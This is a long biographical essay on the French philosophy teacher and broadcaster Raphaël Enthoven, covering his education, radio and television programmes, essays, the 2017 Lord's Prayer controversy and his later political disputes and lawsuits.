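# Raphaël Enthoven: philosophy teacher, broadcaster, essayist and critic of artificial intelligence

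## Studies and teaching

Raphaël Enthoven, born in Paris on 9 November 1975, is a French philosophy teacher, broadcaster and essayist. He has taught in universities, in two of the most selective schools in France and in a private lycée (upper secondary school), but most of the French public knows him from radio and television. In June 2023 he competed against ChatGPT on a school philosophy exam, and he has since argued in print that a machine will never be a philosopher.

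Others readily call Enthoven a philosopher. That is the only word under his name on the speaker agency We Are Minds' page *Raphaël Enthoven*. *Philosophie du sèche-mains* ("Philosophy of the Hand Dryer"), an interview for the review of the French national library (Ion and Mougenot, 2017), also introduces him as one. He rejected the label in an interview with the newspaper Le Figaro in July 2017. He had not discussed the label itself with Ion and Mougenot a few months earlier, but he had drawn a distinction that probably explains why he refused it. He said an intellectual hands down opinions, while a *prof*, everyday French for a teacher, gives people the tools to form their own. He told them that his own opinion "does not count" and that he was glad audiences now wanted the *prof*.

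He also had a bad memory of playing the philosopher on a television talk show in 2011, when the Fukushima nuclear plant exploded. The show invited him to explain that nature escapes human control, alongside a reactor specialist, a journalist and a Japanese woman with family near the plant. He said it went very badly, because people were dying and it was no time for flourishes about Frankenstein. He called the role the *philosophe de service*, the philosopher on duty, whom producers invite for how he speaks rather than what he thinks. "Teacher" describes his qualifications exactly, but his modesty about opinions is harder to believe, since he was presenting a radio column called *La morale de l'info* ("The Moral of the News") when he said this.

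### The agrégation

Enthoven attended the Lycée Henri-IV, a selective state school in Paris, then the École normale supérieure (ENS), which trains many of France's academics and teachers, and he passed the agrégation in philosophy. The agrégation is a national competition through which the state recruits teachers, though short biographies tend to present it as an ENS qualification. The education ministry sets the number of posts, a jury ranks the candidates, and the ministry's human resources directorate publishes the official list. Both the ENS and ordinary universities prepare students for it. The Université de Caen (2025) counted 14 of its students among that year's 85 successful candidates, the highest ranked eleventh.

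Enthoven probably passed the agrégation in philosophy in the late 1990s, since biographies place his university teaching after the exam and his earliest dated teaching post began in 2000. The Jury de l'agrégation externe de philosophie (2005) noted that new rules took effect with the 2004 session, so he sat an older version of the tests.

Candidates in the current exam write three papers. The first gives them seven hours to answer a question from any area of philosophy. The second is an essay on a notion announced in advance, and the third is a commentary on a passage by a set author. Devenir enseignant's *Programme de la session 2027* (2026) lists life as the notion for 2027 and Plotinus and Marx as the authors. Candidates who pass the written papers give two lessons before the jury, explain a French text, and translate and explain a foreign one.

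Antoine-Mahut (2025), in *Rapport du jury*, reports that in a recent year, of the 635 people who sat the third paper, 194 reached the orals and 85 won posts, a success rate of 13.38%. Marks are low. In 2025, the average for the seven-hour paper, on the question "Is knowledge desirable?", was 7.78 out of 20, and even the winners averaged only 11.81 over the whole competition. The examiners complained that the same plan turned up so often they felt they were rereading one script. It started with Plato on the love of wisdom, moved to Nietzsche's suspicion of it, and ended with Kant setting a sensible limit. They attributed this to weak analysis of the question or a lack of philosophical commitment.

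Someone who passes the agrégation, called an agrégé, becomes a civil servant with a secure teaching post, usually in a lycée or in the classes that prepare students for schools like the ENS, and sometimes in a university. A doctorate, which a university awards for a thesis based on years of original research on a narrow subject, is the normal way into a research career. Many French academics in the humanities hold both, though the two take up time in the same years of a person's life. Antoine-Mahut's report describes new agrégés who win research contracts and ask to postpone their school posts while the schools wait for teachers.

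Enthoven holds a teaching qualification and had already begun to teach when he started a thesis on "The death of God, from Epicurus to Albert Camus". He told Ion and Mougenot that he came to see it would not lead to a university career, because he was "a specialist in nothing". He left it unfinished and turned to radio.

### The bac paper and the dissertation

Much of the work of philosophy agrégés in schools prepares pupils for the written philosophy paper in the baccalauréat, or bac, the school-leaving examination. Every pupil in the final year of the general lycée studies philosophy and sits this paper. According to Lycée Bellevue's *La Philosophie au lycée* (2024), the course takes four hours a week and covers 17 notions, including happiness, the State, language, technology and truth, and the final paper is worth 8% of the bac.

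*Épreuve terminale de philosophie* (2024), published on éduscol, the ministry's website for teachers, sets out the rules for the final philosophy exam. Candidates have four hours to answer one of two questions or explain a passage, and examiners give a single overall mark from 0 to 20. Candidates don't need to know the doctrine of the passage's author. The cover sheet of the Ministère de l'Éducation nationale's *Baccalauréat général session 2023 Philosophie* (2023) also forbids dictionaries.

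A candidate who picks one of the questions writes a dissertation, which in France is a school essay, not a doctoral thesis. The ministry defines it in éduscol's *Les exercices en classe de philosophie* (2020) as the methodical study of a problem that the pupil builds by analysing a question. The problem appears when the pupil asks why anyone would put the question in those terms and finds that the first answer to come to mind is not good enough.

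*Méthode de la dissertation philosophique* (Mélès, 2023), a guide for university students, divides the planning of a philosophy essay into four steps. These steps work well on a question from the 2005 baccalauréat, "Does language serve only to communicate?", for which the education ministry has published an analysis of the problem.

1. Define the terms in a way that any passer-by would accept. Here "to communicate" might be "to pass information to someone else". Mélès tests definitions by hunting for counterexamples. "Armed conflict between countries" fails as a definition of war because it leaves out civil wars, and "conflict" alone fails because it lets in quarrels between colleagues.
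2. Build the problem. The obvious reply is no, since people also use language to make promises and write novels. But if that is obvious, a list of further uses gets nowhere. The ministry's analysis turns instead to the verb "serve", which treats language as a tool. Does a conversation serve a purpose? Does a poem?
3. Find two or three possible answers, each of which becomes a part of the essay. One might hold that language is a tool for exchange, and that even a poem passes something on. Another, that some speech acts on the world instead of describing it, as a promise creates an obligation. A third could deny that language is a tool at all, because nobody stands outside it and decides to pick it up.
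4. Only now gather arguments, examples and authors, and put each under the answer it supports. The British philosopher J. L. Austin, who studied utterances that perform an act, would belong in the part on promises.

The order matters because pupils who begin by writing down everything they remember about language will later try to fit it all in, relevant or not. Mélès even bans philosophers' names from the introduction, arguing that problems justify philosophy and can't themselves be justified by its history. For a four-hour paper, he allows an hour and a quarter for the plan, two and a quarter hours for writing and half an hour for rereading.

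The ministry is less prescriptive. In its guidance, it requires no particular method and warns teachers against formulas that pupils could apply mechanically. But it does require pupils to think for themselves, in a continuous argument for which they take "full responsibility". That requirement is in some tension with how people prepare for exams, as the 2025 agrégation jury found with Plato, Nietzsche and Kant.

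### His posts

The main source for the dates of Enthoven's teaching is *Raphaël Enthoven*, a page by the commercial agency London Speaker Bureau, rather than the institutions where he taught. The page describes France Culture, a public radio station, as a television station, so its other details may also be wrong.

He began with two years at the university of Lyon 3, then moved to Paris 7, later renamed Paris Diderot. The agency gives no dates for either. He taught political philosophy at Sciences Po, the Paris school of political science, from 2000 to 2003 and again from 2005 to 2007. In 2002 and 2003 he also ran the general philosophy seminar at the Université populaire de Caen, which the essayist Michel Onfray had just founded to offer free lectures that were open to anyone and did not lead to a degree. Enthoven then distanced himself from the project and moved into radio. From 2007 to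 2010 he taught at the École polytechnique, France's best-known engineering school. The overlapping dates suggest part-time teaching more than a settled academic post.

Alongside this he gave public lectures at the Bibliothèque nationale de France, the national library. According to the agency, he hosted a series there on the meaning of life from 2004 to 2009. The library has its own record, a photograph published with Ion and Mougenot's interview, which shows him in the main auditorium lecturing on Camus's early essays *Noces* for his France Culture programme. The caption gives the date as Thursday 14 January 2009, but that day was a Wednesday. The lecture may well belong to January 2010, when the 14th fell on a Thursday and France was marking fifty years since Camus's death.

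In 2013 he began teaching philosophy at the École Jeannine Manuel, a private bilingual school in Paris. His pupils were in the first two years of the lycée, before the compulsory philosophy course begins. Le Monde called him "prof Enthoven" in the headline of an October 2015 profile. It is unclear whether he still teaches there.

### Bergson, Spinoza, Rosset

Enthoven also lectured on Baruch Spinoza, Henri Bergson and Clément Rosset in *Les mardis de la philo* ("Philosophy Tuesdays"), a Paris series for the general public. Of the three, he named only Bergson to Ion and Mougenot. Bergson argued in *Laughter* (1900) that practical need dulls perception, so that people mostly read the labels on things and seldom see the things themselves. Enthoven applied this idea to himself. He said that anyone who goes on television needs a permanent non-stick coating to keep off the label of *philosophe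 de service*. In his view, one resists the label by thinking about the objects in front of one's eyes instead of playing the part that others expect.

The link to Spinoza is a matter of interpretation. Spinoza held in the *Ethics* that an emotion has less power over people once they form a clear idea of it, and that people become less passive when they understand the causes of things. Enthoven described the aim of his own work in very similar terms, as freeing people from what they undergo by helping them understand it, or at least place it in a chain of causes larger than themselves. One of his everyday examples was the fly that manufacturers draw inside urinals, which cuts cleaning costs because men aim at it. He took it as a case of people obeying happily so long as nobody gives them an order.

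Rosset, who died in 2018, argued that people rarely accept reality as it is and invent a double of it to console themselves. Academic Influence's *Raphaël Enthoven* lists a 2009 text by Enthoven about him, "Clément Rosset: Le bu et le su", whose title plays on the French for "drunk" (as of a drink) and "known". In the 2017 interview, Enthoven comes closest to Rosset in his impatience with philosophy as comfort. He said that philosophy would be therapy if it put life in order, but that it isn't therapy. In his view, a student makes progress when a certainty gives way to a doubt.

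Enthoven cited Plato's *Parmenides* as a source of his taste for trivial objects. In it, the young Socrates accepts that there are ideas of noble things but doubts that there are ideas of hair, mud and dirt, and Parmenides answers that philosophy has not yet taken hold of him. Enthoven concludes that students writing a dissertation may cite the comic-book cowboy Lucky Luke as properly as Heidegger, and that they do better to cite a Lucky Luke comic they have really read than work by Heidegger they know only at fourth hand.

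## Philosophy on radio and television

Enthoven began his radio career in 2003 and was on the air almost continuously for the next fifteen years. He made most of his programmes for France Culture, then moved in 2015 to Europe 1, a commercial station with a far larger audience. Most of the dates and slots in the table come from two speaker agencies, We Are Minds and London Speaker Bureau, which agree wherever both date a programme.

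| Years | Programme | Station | Slot and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2006 | *Les Vendredis de la philosophie* | France Culture | Fridays |
| 2006–2007 | Political interviews with the magazine L'Express | France Culture | Presidential election season |
| 2007–2011 | *Les Nouveaux Chemins de la connaissance* | France Culture | Monday to Friday, one hour, at 5 pm in 2008–09 |
| From October 2008 | *Philosophie* | Arte (television) | Sundays at 1 pm in the early years, 26 minutes |
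| By 2012 | *Le Monde selon Raphaël Enthoven* | France Culture | Part of the morning programme |
| From September 2012 | *Le Gai Savoir* | France Culture | Sundays, 4 to 5 pm |
| By 2015 | *Imagine* | Arte (television) | Daily, a few minutes |
| 2015–2018 | *La Morale de l'info* | Europe 1 | Daily, three minutes, in the morning programme |
| 2015–2018 | *Qui-Vive* | Europe 1 | Saturdays, 3 to 4 pm |

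### The France Culture years

Enthoven shared *Les Vendredis de la philosophie* ("Philosophy Fridays") with other producers, including the philosopher François Noudelmann. Producers at France Culture usually write and present as well. The agency We Are Minds describes his work in the same years, under a title it translates as *Comments*, as an "oral library" of the classics for a wide audience. This was probably part of the Friday programme, or close to it. He also made audio CDs of interviews about Plato, Montaigne, Descartes, Spinoza, Diderot, Kant and Sartre, all of whom French pupils study at school.

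The interviews with L'Express, timed for the 2007 presidential election, departed from Enthoven's usual subjects to cover politics. Later that year he took over *Les Nouveaux Chemins de la connaissance* ("The New Paths of Knowledge"), the programme that made his name on radio. It was an hour of philosophy, literature and art history every weekday, and it stayed close to classroom teaching. For the 2008 bac season, for example, Enthoven invited philosophy teachers to work through exam-style questions. Carole Diamant took "Can a free man obey?" and Charles Pépin took "How does one prepare to die?"

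Adèle Van Reeth, who had been a columnist on the programme, succeeded him in 2011. She kept the bac series and in early 2017 renamed the programme *Les Chemins de la philosophie*. That year it averaged two million downloads a month, more than any other programme on the station. Van Reeth attributed this to its range and to the loss of the lecturing tone for which people often criticised France Culture, though she insisted that she had not lowered the standard. The figure dates from six years after Enthoven left, so it reflects her programme more than his, although he had already established the daily hour and the mix of subjects.

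In 2022 Van Reeth left to run France Inter, the main public radio station. Géraldine Muhlmann now presents the successor programme, *Avec philosophie*, on weekdays from 10:00 to 10:55. According to the podcast directory Play Podcasts, the new programme uses the old one's feed, which goes back to 2007, and was still adding episodes in 2026.

Enthoven stayed at France Culture after handing over the daily programme. He contributed short commentaries to the morning show under the title *Le Monde selon Raphaël Enthoven* ("The World According to Raphaël Enthoven"). In September 2012 he started *Le Gai Savoir*, an hour-long Sunday afternoon programme in which he read a text closely. It was named after Nietzsche's book *The Gay Science*.

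### *Philosophie* on Arte

*Philosophie* is a programme on Arte, a Franco-German public television channel devoted to culture. According to one online database, it was first broadcast on 19 October 2008 and had 84 episodes in nine seasons up to March 2016. Another database entry, TheTVDB's *Philosophie* (2012), lists eight more episodes in February and March 2021. It is unclear whether Arte still makes the programme in 2026.

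Enthoven usually discusses a subject with a guest, often another philosophy teacher, and they pause to talk about pictures. The first subject was power, a broad notion typical of a school syllabus. The 2021 titles are livelier and much more topical, including "Behind the Mask!", broadcast during the Covid-19 pandemic, "Ecology, Enemy of Progress?" and "Offended Identities?" Another title, "Enough Indignation!", already gives the episode's answer. The last episode, "Is It Possible to Console?", has a title that resembles a baccalauréat exam question, and its subject is relevant to Enthoven's view that philosophy is not therapy.

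By 2021, Enthoven had spent three years on a programme whose format required him to reach a conclusion every morning.

### *La Morale de l'info*

Enthoven worked at Europe 1 from August 2015 to August 2018. His daily column aired in the middle of the morning programme, which Thomas Sotto presented when Enthoven joined. The column's title likened a news item to a fable with a moral. Enthoven would pick a remark or gesture from the news and examine the assumptions behind it.

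*Une année sous le scalpel*, a review in the doctors' newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin of the first book he drew from these columns, retells several of them. In one, Marine Le Pen, then the leader of the far-right Front national, claimed that prices had exploded when France adopted the euro. When two television journalists told her they had not, she replied, "The figures lie!" Enthoven pointed out that this was odd, because instead of disputing the figures or producing better ones, she accepted that they were accurate and accused them of lying anyway, which leaves an opponent with nothing to correct.

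Enthoven devoted one column to François Fillon, the conservative candidate for president in 2017. People had roughed up journalists during Fillon's campaign, while the press was investigating the parliamentary job he had given his wife. Fillon told the journalists to ask themselves whether they were partly responsible. Enthoven saw this as an example of a general habit of asking for the reasons behind an act before judging it. He argued that the same habit makes people respond to an Islamist attack by first asking what the victim country's foreign policy had done to provoke it. He added that Fillon seemed to put understanding before judgement only when the victims were journalists.

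Both columns work because the quotations themselves are the evidence. A listener who has heard Le Pen's sentence can immediately check Enthoven's reading of it. The Fillon column is more debatable, since one can ask why something happened without excusing it, but the charge of inconsistency does not depend on that point.

### The Lord's Prayer

In his column of 21 November 2017, Enthoven discussed the Lord's Prayer, shortly before French Catholics were due to change one of its lines. Under a translation agreed in 1966, they had asked God *ne nous soumets pas à la tentation*, "do not submit us to temptation". From 3 December, the first Sunday of Advent, they would say "let us not enter into temptation". *Does God lead us to sin?* (Heneghan, 2017) covers the column and the long history of the translation.

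Enthoven said the change mattered because the Church had dropped the verb *soumettre*, to submit, and with it the idea of submission. He dismissed the obvious explanation, that the problem was temptation. "Islam", he said, literally means submission to God, and the French had known this long before January 2015, when Michel Houellebecq published *Submission*, a novel about a Muslim takeover of France. He concluded that the new line contained a hidden message: God submits us to nothing, "we are not Muslims, we believe freely".

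The facts about the verb and the word "Islam" are right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. In the old line, people feared submission to temptation, so removing the verb removed nothing about obedience to God. The Church also kept "thy will be done", which anyone trying to take submission out of the Lord's Prayer would have changed first.

The Church also had a good reason of its own for the change. Critics had complained for decades that the 1966 wording made God steer people towards sin. Emmanuel Schwab, a Paris priest, told Heneghan that it led some people to imagine God throwing banana peels in front of them to see if they would slip. Part of the difficulty is that the Greek word *peirasmos* in the Gospels can mean a trial or a temptation. Some French theologians dislike even the new line because they would have preferred "trial".

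The dates also weaken Enthoven's argument. The Vatican had approved the new wording four years earlier, well before the day Houellebecq's novel came out and the satirical magazine Charlie Hebdo was attacked. Parishes waited only because the bishops wanted to introduce the line together with a new missal, the book of prayers for Mass, and Rome had sent the missal's translation back. Spanish and Portuguese Catholics already asked God not to let them fall into temptation.

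A weaker version of Enthoven's claim could be defended. Words can take on meanings that nobody intended, and some churchgoers in France in 2017 may have noticed that a word with Muslim associations had gone. But that claim is about what people hear, whereas Enthoven had attributed the message to the prayer itself.

Olivier Ribadeau Dumas, a spokesman for the Church, called the column "simply sad and ridiculous" on Twitter the same day. The Muslim news site SaphirNews called the argument "a grotesque shortcut". Two days later, Enthoven said "hundreds, thousands of comments" had slowly convinced him that he had said something stupid. In an interview with the Catholic daily La Croix, he admitted he had been wrong to see the translation as a reflection of French worries about Islam.

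Enthoven apologised without much hedging. Pierre-Hervé Grosjean, a priest and blogger, thanked him and remarked how rarely a public figure admits an error. Grosjean also shared his opposition to the *procès d'intention*, which means condemning people for motives that one has merely attributed to them. The term fairly describes Enthoven's mistake, because he had made up the Church's hidden message himself, whereas he had criticised Le Pen and Fillon for words they had actually said.

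### An hour or three minutes

Three minutes of speech at a normal pace is around 500 words, a fraction of what a bac candidate writes. That leaves little room for the counterexamples that Mélès wants students to look for. Just one counterexample, the Spanish wording, would have made Enthoven hesitate over what he said about the prayer.

Enthoven spoke alone on Europe 1, so the objection came from listeners on social media over the next two days. In an hour-long programme with a guest, someone would probably have raised it in the first ten minutes. A theologian would have asked what "submit" governs in the sentence, and Enthoven could have revised his argument on air.

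The long form also depends less on the presenter's opinion. A presenter can spend an hour helping listeners understand a page of Camus without giving a verdict, whereas a column called "The Moral of the News" has to draw a moral each time. If Enthoven spoke every weekday for forty weeks a year, he needed about 600 morals in three years, and some of them were probably foolish.

A short column still suits an observation that listeners can check as they hear it. The point about Le Pen's figures, for example, takes a minute to make and would gain little from an hour. The format suits a theory about hidden meanings badly, because defending one mostly means ruling out more ordinary explanations.

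### Admirers and critics

Enthoven's favourable reviewers compare him to Roland Barthes, the critic who found unspoken beliefs in wrestling matches, soap powder and steak and chips in *Mythologies* (1957). Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Mythologies d'aujourd'hui*, a review of earlier pieces, calls him a "neo-Barthesian prince". Its example is French notices that now say *Patientez!*, roughly "be patient!", instead of "wait". Behind the courtesy, one can hear "get in the queue", "stay behind the line" and above all "shut up". The newspaper's later review compares his position to that of the political thinker Raymond Aron, who called himself a "committed spectator". On this view, Enthoven is close enough to events to care about them but distant enough to avoid being hurt by them.

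The earlier review is less sure about the fashion for consulting philosophers, of which Enthoven is a part, and remarks that nobody can now discuss bus lanes or sorting household rubbish without asking one. Enthoven welcomes the change, saying in the review that philosophy can at last come down from the clouds and get its hands dirty. Since 2004 he has also organised public meetings with philosophers, writers and art historians, inspired by the theatre director Antoine Vitez's slogan "elitism for all".

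Emily Herring, a biographer of Bergson, argues in *Au revoir les philosophes* that French celebrity philosophers have lost the respect their predecessors enjoyed. She dates the change to the last decades of the twentieth century, when Bernard-Henri Lévy turned philosophy into a spectacle of open shirts and theatrical poses. In her view, Enthoven, Michel Onfray and Alain Finkielkraut "seem mainly interested in generating good TV ratings".

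This account of Enthoven's motives fits his career poorly. Someone who mainly wanted ratings would not have spent a dozen years at France Culture or made 26-minute conversations about power for Arte. Herring's complaint about style is harder to answer. Enthoven's remark about dirty hands defends his choice to discuss bus lanes but not how he discusses them, since a philosopher can do so carefully or for effect.

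He has drawn harsher criticism for his politics. We Are Minds, whose biography of him stops in 2019, lists no new programme after he left Europe 1, but he continued to appear on other people's programmes. In June 2021 he said that he would vote for Le Pen in a presidential run-off against Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the leader of the radical left party La France insoumise. He repeated his slogan, "Rather Trump than Chávez", on the news channel LCI, and the next day he told Europe 1 listeners that Le Pen's and Mélenchon's parties were equally dangerous.

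*Médias & extrême droite*, a leaflet by the left-wing media-monitoring group Acrimed, attacked Enthoven as a *philosophe médiatique* (media philosopher). Acrimed heard an echo of the 1930s slogan "Rather Hitler than the Popular Front" in his remarks, and added that he knew it. That addition is itself a *procès d'intention*, an accusation based on presumed intentions. A simpler objection is that Enthoven said in 2017 that his own opinion did not count, but explained on air in 2021 how he would vote.

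## Essays, novels and the weekly Franc-Tireur

Enthoven wrote for magazines before he made his name on radio, and many of his essays first appeared as short columns. According to the agency Speakers Academy, he worked at the literary monthly *Lire* from 2002 to 2005, then helped launch *Philosophie Magazine* and wrote a column for it from the first issue. His first book, *Un jeu d'enfant: la philosophie* ("Child's Play: Philosophy"), came out in 2007 and is part essay, part novel.

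Gallimard then collected the columns in three volumes: *L'Endroit du décor* (2009), *Le Philosophe de service* (2011) and *Matière première* ("Raw Material", 2013). Enthoven likes puns. TLmagazine gives the column's title as "Le chant des signes" ("the song of signs"), which in French sounds the same as "the song of swans". *L'Endroit du décor* reverses *l'envers du décor*, a stock phrase for what goes on behind the scenes. The *endroit* of a cloth is the side meant to show, which suits the columns, since Enthoven looks for meaning in what everybody can already see.

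He doesn't regard this as simplified philosophy. He told Ion and Mougenot that philosophy can't be summarised, because its method matters more than its content. He also said that *vulgarisation*, the usual French word for writing about difficult subjects for a wide public, treats that public as vulgar. He prefers Diderot's aim of making philosophy popular, which means looking for the simplest word rather than the one that most simplifies the idea.

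### The driver and the GPS

According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's review, one piece in *Matière première* is about a driver who follows a GPS. He thinks he is driving, but he is being led by a voice that isn't really talking to him. Enthoven takes this familiar experience and uses the two meanings of *conduire*, to drive a car and to lead a person, to turn the driver into a passenger. He then extends the idea to life in general.

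That last step is doubtful, because people would be fairly free if life were like driving with a satnav. The driver chooses the destination before the voice starts and can ignore it at the next junction, after which the machine works out a new route.

Reviewers compare such pieces to Roland Barthes's, and the comparison is fair up to a point. Barthes (1957) collected texts written between 1954 and 1956 in *Mythologies* and presented them partly as an ideological critique of the language of mass culture. His closing essay explains the method through a magazine cover on which a young Black soldier in French uniform salutes. At the first level, the picture means that a soldier is saluting the flag. That meaning then becomes the sign for a second one, that France is a great empire which all its sons serve willingly, whatever their colour. Barthes called this second level myth, which makes something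 people built at a particular time, here a colonial empire, look natural.

Enthoven shares Barthes's taste for humble objects. His piece on the "tradi", the traditional baguette that provincial families buy after Mass, reminded Le Quotidien du Médecin of Barthes on steak and chips. But while Barthes showed that things that looked timeless belonged to a particular period, Enthoven usually looks for the timeless part of something current. He told Ion and Mougenot that nothing about contemporary phenomena is new, and that philosophy tries to grasp what lasts within what passes.

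The hand dryer of the interview's title is an example. It sucks in faecal particles from the air of a public toilet and blows them on to freshly washed hands. Enthoven calls this "return to sender" and compares it to the episode in the *Odyssey* where Ulysses rests within sight of Ithaca, his men open the bag that holds the winds, and the storm carries them back to where they started. The comparison is funny and memorable, but it explains nothing about hand dryers. Barthes, who wrote about detergent advertising, would probably have asked how manufacturers came to market hot air as hygienic.

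Other pieces analyse expressions. Enthoven objects to *démondialisation*, the idea of rolling back globalisation, because the word implies a return to the past, and "no step backwards makes a new idea". But a prefix is not enough to refute a policy. By the same reasoning decolonisation was a step backwards, yet the countries that became independent did not go back to what they had been before conquest.

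Le Quotidien du Médecin's one complaint about the book was that Enthoven, a smoker, returns too often to "the empire of the pink lung", his name for the campaign against tobacco. The reviewer found those pieces bad-tempered rather than witty.

### Proust and snobbery

In 2013 Enthoven also published *Dictionnaire amoureux de Marcel Proust* with his father, the publisher Jean-Paul Enthoven. It belongs to a series in which writers explain something they love in alphabetical entries, and it won the Femina prize for essays. He has read Proust in public with Karol Beffa at the piano.

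*Le Snobisme* (2015) is a conversation about snobbery, one of Proust's great subjects, with Adèle Van Reeth, who succeeded Enthoven on the daily France Culture programme. He told Ion and Mougenot that condemning all media work is "very comfortable, like all snobbery", because the person who stays away mistakes retreat for defiance. He thought it braver to go on air, knowing what to expect, and try to slip in something nobody had asked for.

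This may describe some academics, but others stay away because they doubt the format leaves room for what they know. Enthoven partly agreed with them, saying in the same interview that the wider a person's audience, the harder it is to stay subtle.

### Nudges and provisional morals

*Little Brother* (2017), a book of 118 pages, applies the method to politics. According to *Actualités de la bêtise*, a favourable review in Le Quotidien du Médecin, Enthoven thinks people worry too much about surveillance from above, the Big Brother of George Orwell's novel, and too little about nudges, small arrangements that steer behaviour without an order or a ban. Examples include the image of a fly in a urinal and a hotel notice telling guests that 75% of them already reuse their towels.

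Enthoven finds nudges treacherous because they leave nothing to disobey. In the 2017 interview, he linked them to Tocqueville's fear of a despotism that would govern democratic citizens gently. Defenders reply that no arrangement is neutral, since a canteen has to put something within easy reach, whether fruit or cake. The towel notice's purpose is also clear, and a guest who ignores it faces no penalty. Enthoven's worry applies better to arrangements that people don't notice.

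He connects nudges with *vivre ensemble* ("living together"), a phrase French politicians use for harmony between communities. He thinks the phrase can mean everything at once because it means nothing in particular. He also harshly criticizes selfies, in which people "disguise themselves as an idea of themselves", and the politeness of Uber drivers, which he thinks is addressed to nobody.

*Morales provisoires* (2018), a 557-page volume from Éditions de l'Observatoire, and its sequel, *Nouvelles morales provisoires* (2019), collect Enthoven's daily radio columns on the news. Their titles recall Descartes, who adopted a provisional moral code to live by while he doubted everything else.

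Enthoven often criticizes politicians who claim to be transparent. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, he takes Rousseau's *Confessions* as the model. Rousseau is proud of his frankness, but it hides his vanity, and every show of transparency is one more performance. This argument fits confessions better than public accounts, which outsiders can check however vain the person who publishes them. In the Fillon affair, records would have been more useful than sincerity for establishing what work Fillon's wife had done for her parliamentary salary.

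### *Le Temps gagné* and *L'Albatros*

Enthoven published the novel *Le Temps gagné* in 2020. The title, "Time Gained" or "Time Saved", reverses the "lost time" of Proust's *À la recherche du temps perdu*. The novel draws on Enthoven's early life, and much of the attention it received focused on identifying the people behind its characters. Proust objected to this way of reading in *Contre Sainte-Beuve*, where he argued that a book comes from a different self from the one its author shows in company. Enthoven can use this defence only in part, since a novel so close to recognisable people encourages readers to guess who they are.

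Enthoven followed *L'Esprit artificiel* (2024), his essay on artificial intelligence, with *L'Albatros* on 20 August 2025. The book distributor SIDE's catalogue summarises it as the story of a son who accompanies his mother through an incurable and disabling disease. She is a pianist whose hands the illness paralyses, and a writer who watches over the dead. The title suggests Baudelaire's poem of the same name, in which sailors mock a seabird because the wings it flies with stop it from walking on deck.

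### The weekly Franc-Tireur

Since 2021 Enthoven's main press outlet has been Franc-Tireur, an opinion weekly launched that November by CMI France, the press group of the Czech businessman Daniel Křetínský. The founders took the name, which means an irregular fighter or a maverick, from a Resistance newspaper of the Second World War. Caroline Fourest, a feminist essayist and film director who co-founded the weekly, has been its editorial director since April 2022.

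A November 2025 issue of Franc-Tireur, whose motto is "Reason is a fight", illustrates what its editors oppose. In her editorial, Fourest attacks a 28-point American peace plan for Ukraine because it would limit Ukraine's army in exchange for vague guarantees and leave Russia free to rebuild and invade again. A long report on the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, denies that she has worked an economic miracle. It credits the improvement largely to her predecessor Mario Draghi and €192 billion of European recovery money, and accuses her government of pressuring public television and restricting gay couples' rights. In an interview, the former education minister Jean-Michel Blanquer accuses La France insoumise of making secularism look old-fashioned.

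The weekly thus opposes both the far right and the radical left, and defends secularism and a common citizenship against the claims of separate groups. It does not always meet the standard of proof its motto implies. To support her suspicion that the peace plan was translated from Russian, Fourest cites unnamed "fine analysts" and Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. Grok could point out odd phrases in the text, but it could not determine who wrote them.

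### Diversity and antisemitism

Enthoven's own politics are similar, and he had set out part of them well before the weekly existed. In *Matière première* he argued that celebrating diversity, however well meant, implicitly treats whiteness as the norm and everyone else as a welcome deviation from it. The observation is perceptive, since people do call a person "diverse" when they mean "not white". But the norm may exist even if nobody celebrates diversity. If nearly everyone on a television panel is white, the panel doesn't change when its producer stops talking about diversity.

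In a post on 1 May 2024, Enthoven called La France insoumise a "detestable, violent, conspiratorial, passionately antisemitic movement". The party sued him for public insult, and the Paris criminal court acquitted him in November 2025, according to Getty Images' *French philopher acquitted after labelling LFI as a "violent, antisemitic" party* (2025). In French law, insult is abuse that alleges no specific fact, while defamation alleges a fact that harms someone's honour. The acquittal therefore does not establish that his description of the party was true.

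According to Particle.news' *Raphaël Enthoven Confronts LFI in Paris Court Over ‘Antisemitic’ Label*, Enthoven's lawyer, Richard Malka, used the hearing to examine the party's own conduct. He called witnesses, including Yonathan Arfi, the head of the main federation of Jewish organisations in France, who spoke of an "ambient antisemitism". The defence cited a poster caricaturing the television host Cyril Hanouna, which the party had withdrawn, and the phrase "celestial dragons", the name of a ruling caste in a Japanese comic, which some internet users use as code for Jews. The prosecutor said that strong language such as Enthoven's may be acceptable if it has a basis in fact and is part of a debate of public interest.

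This evidence supports a weaker claim than the one Enthoven made. Ambient antisemitism can consist of hints and careless images that a party tolerates, whereas "passionately" attributes a strong feeling to a whole movement. The poster also dates from March 2025, ten months after his post, so it may confirm his opinion but can't have been a reason for it.

The party's defenders regard the whole accusation as a smear. À contretemps' *Réponse collective à une infamie* (2024) argues that critics call La France insoumise antisemitic because the party denounces the killing of civilians in Gaza. The editors who republished the text added that they did not necessarily agree with every argument. The distinction between hostility to a government and hostility to Jews is essential, and some accusers ignore it. But it doesn't answer the objections to the poster or the celestial dragons, since neither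 is a criticism of Israeli policy.

### Rokhaya Diallo and Aurélien Bellanger

Enthoven has also sued for defamation himself. He took Rokhaya Diallo, a journalist and antiracism campaigner, to court after she accused him of a "malign obsession" with her, and the court cleared her. Diallo described the case in The Guardian in November 2023 as an attempt by a powerful man to silence an outspoken Black woman, and said he had harassed her on X. By suing, Enthoven maintained that her phrase had damaged his honour. He could fairly say that public campaigners must expect repeated criticism, and that repetition alone doesn't prove an obsession. But tolerance for harsh words protected Diallo in this case and Enthoven in the later one, so he is poorly placed to claim it only for himself.

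Enthoven is the model for Taillevent, a philosopher in Aurélien Bellanger's satirical novel *Les derniers jours du Parti socialiste* ("The Last Days of the Socialist Party"), published in August 2024. In the novel, a Socialist official recruits Taillevent and a second philosopher, modelled on Michel Onfray, after the terrorist attacks of 2015 and founds a secularist movement whose main target is Islam. Fourest also appears under another name. The movement stands for the Printemps républicain, a real group that campaigns for secularism. Bellanger said that this group, with "a small group of mediocre intellectuals" around it, had made a far-right victory possible in France.

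Bellanger can exaggerate as a satirist, but he is making a claim about causes, and Enthoven's record supports it only in part. When the movement of Marion Maréchal, Marine Le Pen's niece, invited Enthoven to speak in September 2019, he went as an opponent. Arthur Goldhammer discussed the invitation on his blog. The weekly Enthoven writes for is also plainly hostile to Meloni. Bellanger's better argument is that respected secularists can help the far right without liking it, by treating Islam as the country's central problem and the radical left as the greater danger. Enthoven's 2021 statement that he would choose Le Pen over Mélenchon is stronger evidence for this argument than fiction can provide.

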